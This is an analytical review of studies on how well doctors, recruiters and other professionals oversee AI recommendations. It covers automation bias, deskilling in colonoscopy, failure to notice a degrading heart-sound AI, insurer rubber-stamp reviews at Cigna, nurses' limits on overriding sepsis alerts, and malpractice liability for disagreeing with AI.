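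The second figure doesn't by itself show that the rejections were a mistake. Clinicians may have rejected the AI mainly on difficult images, where it could have been doing even worse than they were. To check, we need the AI's own accuracy in those 104 readings. Yi and colleagues don't report it, but we can estimate a range from their tables. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, which account for 1,235 readings. In 379 of those, the clinicians started with another diagnosis and accepted the AI's. In another 787 to 792, they had reached the right diagnosis on their own at first. That leaves 64 to 69 readings in which they rejected a correct recommendation, or 62 to 66 percent of the 104.

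So the rejected advice was about twice as likely to be right as the diagnosis that replaced it. The clinicians had some ability to spot the AI's errors, since it was right 95 percent of the time overall and much less often where they rejected its advice. But they couldn't spot errors well enough to beat the AI, which was still right in most of the cases they rejected.

Experience made a large difference. The professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and the AI in 13 or 14. The senior residents were right in 14 of 30, and the AI in between 10 and 16. The junior residents were right in only 8 of 48, and the AI in at least 34. A rule against overriding this AI would have helped the junior residents a good deal and made little difference to the professors and senior residents.

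However, rejections account for only about half of the gap between the clinicians and the AI. In 33 readings, a clinician who had originally given the same correct diagnosis as the AI gave a wrong one three months later, even with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. Yi and colleagues think this reflects ordinary variation in how the same person reads the same image, which Kahneman calls noise. It accounts for nearly all of the professors' gap. Their considered disagreements with the AI lowered their score by two or three readings out of 300, while this inconsistency lowered it by 13 or 14.

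The clinicians typically spent three seconds on an image, so they had little time to weigh the evidence before overriding the AI. The researchers treated the answer two specialists agreed on as correct and dropped every image on which the two disagreed. Those are presumably the images where a professor's opinion would have been most useful. The AI-assisted reading always came second, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

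*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, by Peng Liu and colleagues, found a similar pattern across data from 52 clinical studies (abstract quoted in a health forum by Fitton, 2025). AI improved clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely achieved full complementarity. Juniors gained more than seniors, and clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made up their own minds first.

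That last result may simply reflect that doctors who look at both together are less attached to a first impression, and so agree with the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, more agreement will raise their average accuracy. They wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing when the AI is wrong, and they may well be worse.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Most of these experiments gave people very little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. It is therefore unsurprising that participants misjudged when to trust the AI.

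Berger and colleagues then compared experiments with and without feedback:

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In the last two rows, an explanation of why the AI reached its answer seems to help only people who can check, case by case, whether such explanations are any good. People who can't may find a fluent explanation persuasive whether or not it is sound.

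The evidence for this is thin. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and the figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effects. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, so feedback may have reduced the losses without producing any synergy. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues allowed for other study features one at a time, but they say experiments are needed to establish the cause.

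In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to go on. This is useful, but someone who learns to defer to a better AI can at best match its performance. To do better than the AI, they have to learn which particular cases it gets wrong. That is harder, and they will see fewer such cases to learn from as the AI improves. If an AI errs in 2 percent of cases, a session of 30 trials contains an average of 0.6 errors.

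Professionals may not get much feedback at work either. Bail judges can't learn what the defendants they jailed would have done if released, and an emergency doctor may not hear what became of a patient who moved to another ward. A hospital could at least send its doctors the outcomes of their overrides.

### The chess precedent

Chess players have been working with machines stronger than themselves for longer than any profession has. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The idea developed into "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and chess programs (known as engines). In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one of these tournaments with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov later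 credited their skill at directing the engines and comparing what the different ones suggested.

Human–engine chess teams were still winning eight years after an engine beat the best human player. This is a counterexample to the idea that people become a burden as soon as the AI is better alone.

The advantage didn't last. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and engines playing alone won 42, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't account for how many of each entered. Teams seem to have lost their edge in the next few years, as engines kept improving and the tournaments died out, though nobody can say exactly when. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person can still take part without hurting the results, mostly by playing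 the engine's moves.

Chess players had better conditions for learning to work with a machine than people in almost any workplace. They knew the result of every game, had thousands of games to learn from, and could consult engines for as long as the clock allowed. They still lost their advantage once the engines became much stronger, which suggests that better training can extend the period in which people add something, perhaps by years, but not indefinitely.

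The comparison is weaker where the expert has information the AI lacks. A chess engine has all the relevant information about a position. Reading an eardrum image or answering a written case is similar, and most of the medical experiments used tasks of this kind. But a doctor on a ward can press on the patient's abdomen, or ask again about the medicines and get a different answer. Experiments that give the doctor and the AI the same text leave out this extra information, so they probably understate what the doctor could contribute.

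## Do experts still catch errors when they rely on the AI?

Doctors can use what they learn at the bedside to correct an AI only if they keep looking for reasons to disagree with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines find this hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated much of the work because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators still had to watch the system and take over when it failed. But people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, and operators who rarely run the plant themselves lose the skills they need in an emergency. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most thoroughly trained operators.

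Something similar could happen to a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with an AI. If the AI is wrong on one scan in ten, the radiologist meets about five errors a day and learns what they look like. If it is wrong on one in 1,000, the radiologist meets about one every four working weeks. Checking also becomes less worthwhile. At five minutes a scan, finding one error takes about 50 minutes with the first AI and more than 80 hours with the second. A radiologist who then stops reading scans independently may eventually lose the ability to do so. It matters to a hospital whether its radiologists are making less effort or have lost the skill, because a bonus for careful work might fix the first problem but wouldn't fix the second.

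### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI going wrong. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96 percent accurate, but had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further hint that something was wrong.

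The participants' accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done before seeing its advice. In the last block, the AI was wrong on every yes/no question, so participants were right only when they rejected its answer. They rejected only 58 percent of its errors, not much more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

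After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. Another 12 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

One likely reason so few noticed is that an expert who makes mistakes will often disagree with a good AI too. Suppose a doctor working alone is right three times in four, and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The doctor would disagree with a 96 percent accurate AI on about 27 recordings in 100, mostly because of the doctor's own errors. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60 percent, they would disagree on 45 in 100. In a block of ten recordings, disagreements would rise from about three to four or five, which could easily be chance. Anyone who counted disagreements over several hundred cases would see the difference.

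The participants' behavior in the last block is harder to excuse. The same hypothetical doctor would have disagreed with the AI on seven or eight of the ten recordings. If the AI were 96 percent accurate, the chance of seven or more disagreements would be less than 1 percent. Many participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. Those who gave an answer before seeing the AI's lost confidence in that first answer sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although their first answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent may have led participants to question their own judgment. That would have been reasonable at the start, because when the doctor disagrees with an AI that really is 96 percent accurate, the AI is right about nine times in ten.

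The experiment tested oversight under artificial conditions. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience did not change the results. Participants could not examine patients or check vital signs, and they apparently got no feedback on their answers. A real system would also be unlikely to fall from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. A slower or smaller decline would presumably be harder to notice, but a doctor on a ward would also have more evidence to help detect it.

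### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues also tested cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think a case through for themselves. Half of the participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. The other half saw the advice before answering. The researchers expected people who had already formed a view to be better at rejecting bad advice.

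Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52 percent right, against 65 percent for the group that saw the advice first. The mismatched images can't easily explain this, because the participants who judged first had the same images when they gave their first answers, and those answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks. These participants must have changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

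One possible reason is that cognitive forcing makes every disagreement explicit. Doctors who commit to an answer and then repeatedly see a supposedly excellent system contradict them may conclude that they are the ones who are wrong. This fits the fall in confidence, but 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block are too few to conclude that judging first does harm.

Other research supports having doctors judge first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, a researcher named Xu reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly if it came with an explanation written by a language model. The heart-sound AI, by contrast, gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal. A persuasive explanation may have more influence on doctors who haven't yet formed an opinion. If so, judging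 first would protect them better against a plausible explanation than against a bare label, though no experiment here tested that directly. Schlicker and colleagues mention that making an independent assessment each time may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

### Doctors who saw the results

The participants in the heart-sound experiment had no easy way to learn that the AI was wrong, but the 223 doctors in the drug experiments mentioned at the start could see whether each patient recovered. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave each doctor 60 fictional patients and let them decide whom to treat. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless.

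In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Label | Share of patients treated | Judged effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
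| Drug worked (105 doctors) | High | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug was useless (118 doctors) | High | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the labels, the doctors also changed the evidence they collected. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled high and would have seen about 16 of them recover, but treated 11 of the 30 labelled low and would have seen about eight recover. A doctor who mainly remembered patients getting better after the drug would conclude that it worked, and that it worked best in patients labelled high. The doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, of whom roughly 18 in 25 also recovered, to find out that the drug did nothing. In line with this explanation, doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more highly.

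Feedback isn't enough if people collect it unevenly and have to compare the rates in their heads. An override would have produced better evidence, because every untreated "high" patient gave the doctor a chance to see that the drug made no difference.

The experiments show less about medical expertise. The disease was fictional, so the doctors couldn't draw on what they knew about real illnesses. The researchers recruited them online, took their word that they were doctors, and didn't say whether the AI had passed any tests. Many doctors probably assumed it had. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable, or who liked AI in general, were not measurably more influenced by the labels.

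The effect may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues got much the same results in an earlier version with members of the public, in which they did not explicitly present the labels as the work of an AI.

### Automation bias or bad information?

The same doubt applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each case, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

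Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

The lower scores may just reflect bad information. A wrong laboratory result would lower doctors' scores too, and few people would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule this out. No doctors worked without AI, so we don't know whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. The trial also didn't test doctors who received the same errors from a human colleague.

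*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that supports the objection. Researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

But bad information doesn't explain why people miss things they can find unaided. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The AI had given them no false finding to believe, but they apparently treated the absence of a mark as a reason to stop looking. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, so the size of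 the drop may not carry over to routine screening. It is still better evidence than Qazi's trial that people check less carefully when they have an AI, because it compares the same readers with and without one.

A trusted colleague who said nothing might have had the same effect. Whether doctors defer to machines in particular or to advice in general makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the error. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article by researchers who found that doctors failed to filter out inaccurate advice, points out that nobody can regulate the advice doctors give one another, but developers can change how an AI presents its advice.

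A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this. Seventy-two doctors with AI training again diagnosed six cases, three with planted errors, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic-light colour derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models probably account for part of the gain, because errors are easier to catch when doctors know which recommendations are suspect.

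These trials also involved no real patients and far more errors than a doctor would normally meet. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, which tested whether a statistical classifier could tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The classifier did little better than guessing. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had mostly ignored them, and it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

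### When checking isn't worth the effort

People can have sensible reasons to stop checking an AI's advice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate. The recruiter can follow the AI without any effort, or make the effort to investigate, which always reveals the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of investigating subtracts C, investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

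Suppose C is 0.1, so the recruiter investigates a candidate only when the chance of error is above 10 percent. If an AI leaves a 20 percent chance of error on every candidate, the recruiter investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves a 5 percent chance, the recruiter investigates nobody and makes five mistakes per 100 candidates. The better AI leads to worse decisions even though the recruiter is acting rationally. A heavy workload makes checking more burdensome, and legal liability makes errors more serious, but the recruiter still weighs the burden of checking against the risk of error.

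In Dell'Acqua's model, algorithm aversion never hurts and sometimes helps, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI investigates more often, and investigating always reveals the truth. This is probably the clearest theoretical case for buffering as a safeguard, but it depends heavily on the assumption that an expert who investigates will be right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and that it rules out cases in which an overconfident person rejects advice from a more accurate AI.

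To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time. They knew which one they had, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click on each section of an application to read it, which gave Dell'Acqua a measure of effort.

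Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate. But the second group also spent more time and clicked more than recruiters with no AI. So the difference may come as much from a mediocre AI making people work harder as from a good one making them careless.

The effect on accuracy is weaker than the title suggests. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI did significantly better than those with the 85 percent AI only on a score that took their stated confidence into account. The difference in their actual interview decisions was small and could have been chance. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) reads the results as showing that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the stronger one. Collins also notes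 that the instructions described the two AIs in different words, such as "well" and "very well", so it is unclear whether recruiters were reacting to the accuracy figures.

Collins draws the opposite lesson to Dell'Acqua's, that the recruiters relied on the stronger AI too little rather than too much. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had simply accepted its advice, and on Collins's figures, they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Their main problem was that they weren't accurate enough even when they made an effort. More experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think independently, did better than less experienced ones with the 75 percent AI but worse with the 85 percent AI and the perfect one.

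Dell'Acqua's mechanism could still matter a great deal in jobs where checking catches errors. A pharmacist who looks up a patient's allergies will usually get the right answer. But if the AI is so good that the pharmacist decides looking is a waste of time, the rare dangerous prescription that the AI misses will go through.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Most evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

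*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

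The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the later period, they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, 648 against 734 with it. A change in habits seems more likely than that such experienced doctors forgot how to find adenomas in three months while still practising regularly. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box to appear around a polyp may search less actively when working without AI.

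The fall may also have another cause, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Seasonal differences or other changes in who was examined could still have contributed.

The number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most for cancer, found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is only mildly reassuring because advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

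No later study seems to have repeated the Polish one closely, and a longer study in Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI did not deteriorate after the AI was introduced. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients got better even when the AI was off, while those with lower rates neither improved significantly nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors at this one centre may have had unusually good habits.

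*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But invasive cancers tend to be large, so the distraction would have to be extraordinarily strong to make doctors miss half of them. The patients examined without AI may instead have been sicker in ways that the matching didn't capture. If so, this could also have raised the detection rates without AI that made the study look reassuring.

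Neither study measured whether doctors using the AI still noticed adenomas it missed. If a clinic uses AI for every examination, the AI may improve detection by more than a modest loss of unaided skill reduces it. The loss becomes dangerous when the system breaks down or misses something, because the clinic then depends on the doctor.

### A trend or a snapshot?

Most of these studies lasted a single session. They show that people can miss an AI's errors, but not that people miss more of them after years of working with it. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI deteriorated, while participants' unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half of the main task, but their accuracy hardly changed.

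People may also start out with too little scrutiny, so that there is not much left to fade. Dratsch and colleagues, in an experiment that Sánchez reviews, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
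|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists apparently came to trust the AI after ten good suggestions, and 12 bad ones did not remove that trust. The bad suggestions made up 30 percent of those 40 cases, so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good clinical system. Experience helped considerably, which is a reason to worry about future radiologists who train with AI from the beginning and never acquire the same independent skill. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether that worry is justified, because the Polish doctors had learned their trade long before the AI arrived and the Japanese study did not single out beginners.

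Only the colonoscopy studies followed the same professionals for months or years, and their results conflict. To measure how well experts catch errors over time, researchers would have to follow them for at least a year, occasionally plant a known error in the output of an otherwise reliable AI, and compare them with similar experts who had just started using it. They would also need to keep the AI's accuracy constant or account for its improvement. Otherwise, a fall in the number of errors caught could mean either that the experts had become less careful or that the remaining errors had become harder to find.

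## How does expert review turn into nominal sign-off?

In most of the experiments described so far, people had time to look at each case and lost little by disagreeing with the AI. At work, an employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles, who has to approve an objection, and what happens if the objection is wrong. These choices can make review nominal even when the reviewer is skilled and not prone to automation bias.

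### Too many cases

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. The denial letter was signed by a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

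Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. More than a decade ago the company introduced a system called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on a bill with a list of the diagnoses that justify each test, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees said that the directors rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor at the company said it took ten seconds to reject 50.

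According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take about 40 hours. At four minutes each, it would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, so even a conscientious director could not have read all the files.

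In its reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review takes place after treatment, and that these denials make up less than 1 percent of its claims. On a page about the process, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims PxDx checks, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The software matches codes against a list, which is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense, although Cigna says the system involves no algorithms.

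Cigna's best argument is that these denials may nearly all be correct. If coverage depends only on whether a code is on the list, a doctor has little to add, and a 1.2-second review may do no harm. But in that case the doctor's signature doesn't represent a medical judgment. Van Terheyden's case also shows that a longer review isn't always better. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though a deficiency can only be found by testing. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

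Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge let part of the case go ahead and wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even provide oversight of the algorithm, PxDx. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so this was not a finding of fact. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs had no evidence that PxDx had handled their claims.

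In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe "superficial rubber-stamping", while Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026. The parties proposed that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027 to the plaintiffs' request to turn the suit into a class action.

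Time pressure can have the same effect when the recommendation comes from a person. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests for expensive treatments that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Each month Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a dashboard comparing their output. It listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna called this an average, but Day and others understood it as a maximum.

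The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87 percent of the doctors' scores on the dashboard:

score = (cases handled × minutes allowed per case) / minutes worked

In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70 percent or risk losing her job. A doctor handling only cases allotted four minutes could reach that score by spending at most about 5 minutes 43 seconds on each. Day took extra time to check the files and found errors. For instance, one nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and another had recommended refusing a neck scan for someone with an injured hip. The extra time lowered her score, and correcting the errors did not raise it. When she and others asked how often directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, nobody would tell them.

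Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says it forbids rubber-stamping and used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also argues that pressure to work fast would lead doctors to approve requests, because denials take longer. Day and another former director said denials were quicker, because the nurse had already written the wording and the doctor only had to paste it in. If they are right, the way the company prepared its files encouraged hurried doctors to deny requests.

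### When disagreement needs permission

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it didn't account for her patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that, as Beebe understood the rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could be disciplined if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

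UC Davis says that its protocols recommend but don't require a blood test after an alert, and that it disciplines nurses only for overrides that blatantly violate standards of care. Beebe may have misunderstood the rules. But if an experienced nurse believed she couldn't override an alert on her own judgment, being allowed to do so did little to help the patient.

Following the alert may have been a reasonable decision even though the test was negative. Most sepsis alerts are false, and a hospital may reasonably test many patients to find one who needs treatment. The problem is that Beebe would have drawn the blood whether or not she believed the alert.

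Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced a similar choice and refused. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not handle so much fluid and that some might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

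The woman may well have had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. The prediction reached him as an instruction from a colleague, so he had to defy a person to disagree with it. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is right, the catheter was much like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and the patient still needed a nurse who would persist and a doctor close enough to hear him.

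Such rules apparently extend beyond one or two hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review also cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they could override the system, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent were not allowed to override it. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages may not represent the whole profession.

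People don't always stop overriding an algorithm when they need permission to do so. Child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the families with the highest scores, and they still screened out about a third of them. Asking for approval was presumably an ordinary part of their job. It may be harder for a nurse, who may have to find a busy doctor while a patient gets worse and may expect trouble if the alert turns out to be right.

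### When the organisation depends on the tool

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to a company presentation that ProPublica describes, Cigna was then paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Its officials estimated that the change would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the few hundred dollars that former executives said it cost to process a denial in the usual way. A careful review of each claim would have cost more than the denials saved, so the plan, which Cigna adopted, made financial sense only if the doctors' review was very quick.

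Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that it had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, mostly employers and other organisations that pay for health plans, and that it does not profit from denying claims. Even if all of the money went to clients, an insurer presumably wants to offer them lower costs.

The connection is more direct at EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews treatment requests for major insurers. In a separate investigation, ProPublica found that EviCore can adjust its algorithm in ways that lead to more denials, and that under some contracts it makes more money the more it cuts health spending. Under such a contract, a reviewer who overturns too many denials costs the company money, even if every decision is right.

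Groups within an organisation can also depend on a tool for their standing. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a sales organisation that introduced an algorithmic system. The salespeople were used to relying on personal contact with customers and didn't want to change, so they pretended to comply. The technologists promoting the system presented it favourably. The salespeople's apparent compliance made this account more believable, which put more pressure on them to keep pretending. Eventually the organisation adopted the system in earnest, and predictions from large datasets replaced personal knowledge of customers as its main guide.

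The salespeople's buffering backfired because their foot-dragging left a record of cooperation. An open objection would at least have given managers a reason to ask whether the predictions were any good. Professionals who sign outputs they don't believe run the same risk, because their signatures will later look like evidence that experts agree with the AI.

### Who gets the blame

A doctor who overrides an AI may also be easier to sue. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about one who missed a lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged what the radiologist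 missed, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also learned the AI's error rate. This is sensible, because an AI that raises many false alarms will sometimes be right about a scan that a competent radiologist cleared. A lawsuit is likely to involve one of those scans, and jurors who don't know about the false alarms may think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning.

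These results give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's alarms even when they think the alarms are false, since an extra scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed tumour. Agreeing quickly when the AI finds nothing is also a little safer, because jurors are more forgiving of a mistake the AI made too. But these were simulated trials, and according to Bettelheim few legal precedents show what real courts will do.

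According to Penn State, the same team has since used the same hypothetical brain-bleed case to test whether a second look at the scan reduces the blame. The radiologist missed the bleed either way. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan once after the AI had flagged it, but only 53 percent faulted one who read it twice. A second reading may well catch some errors, but it also offers considerable legal protection when it catches nothing. A hospital could therefore have reason to require it even if its radiologists were too rushed to do it properly.

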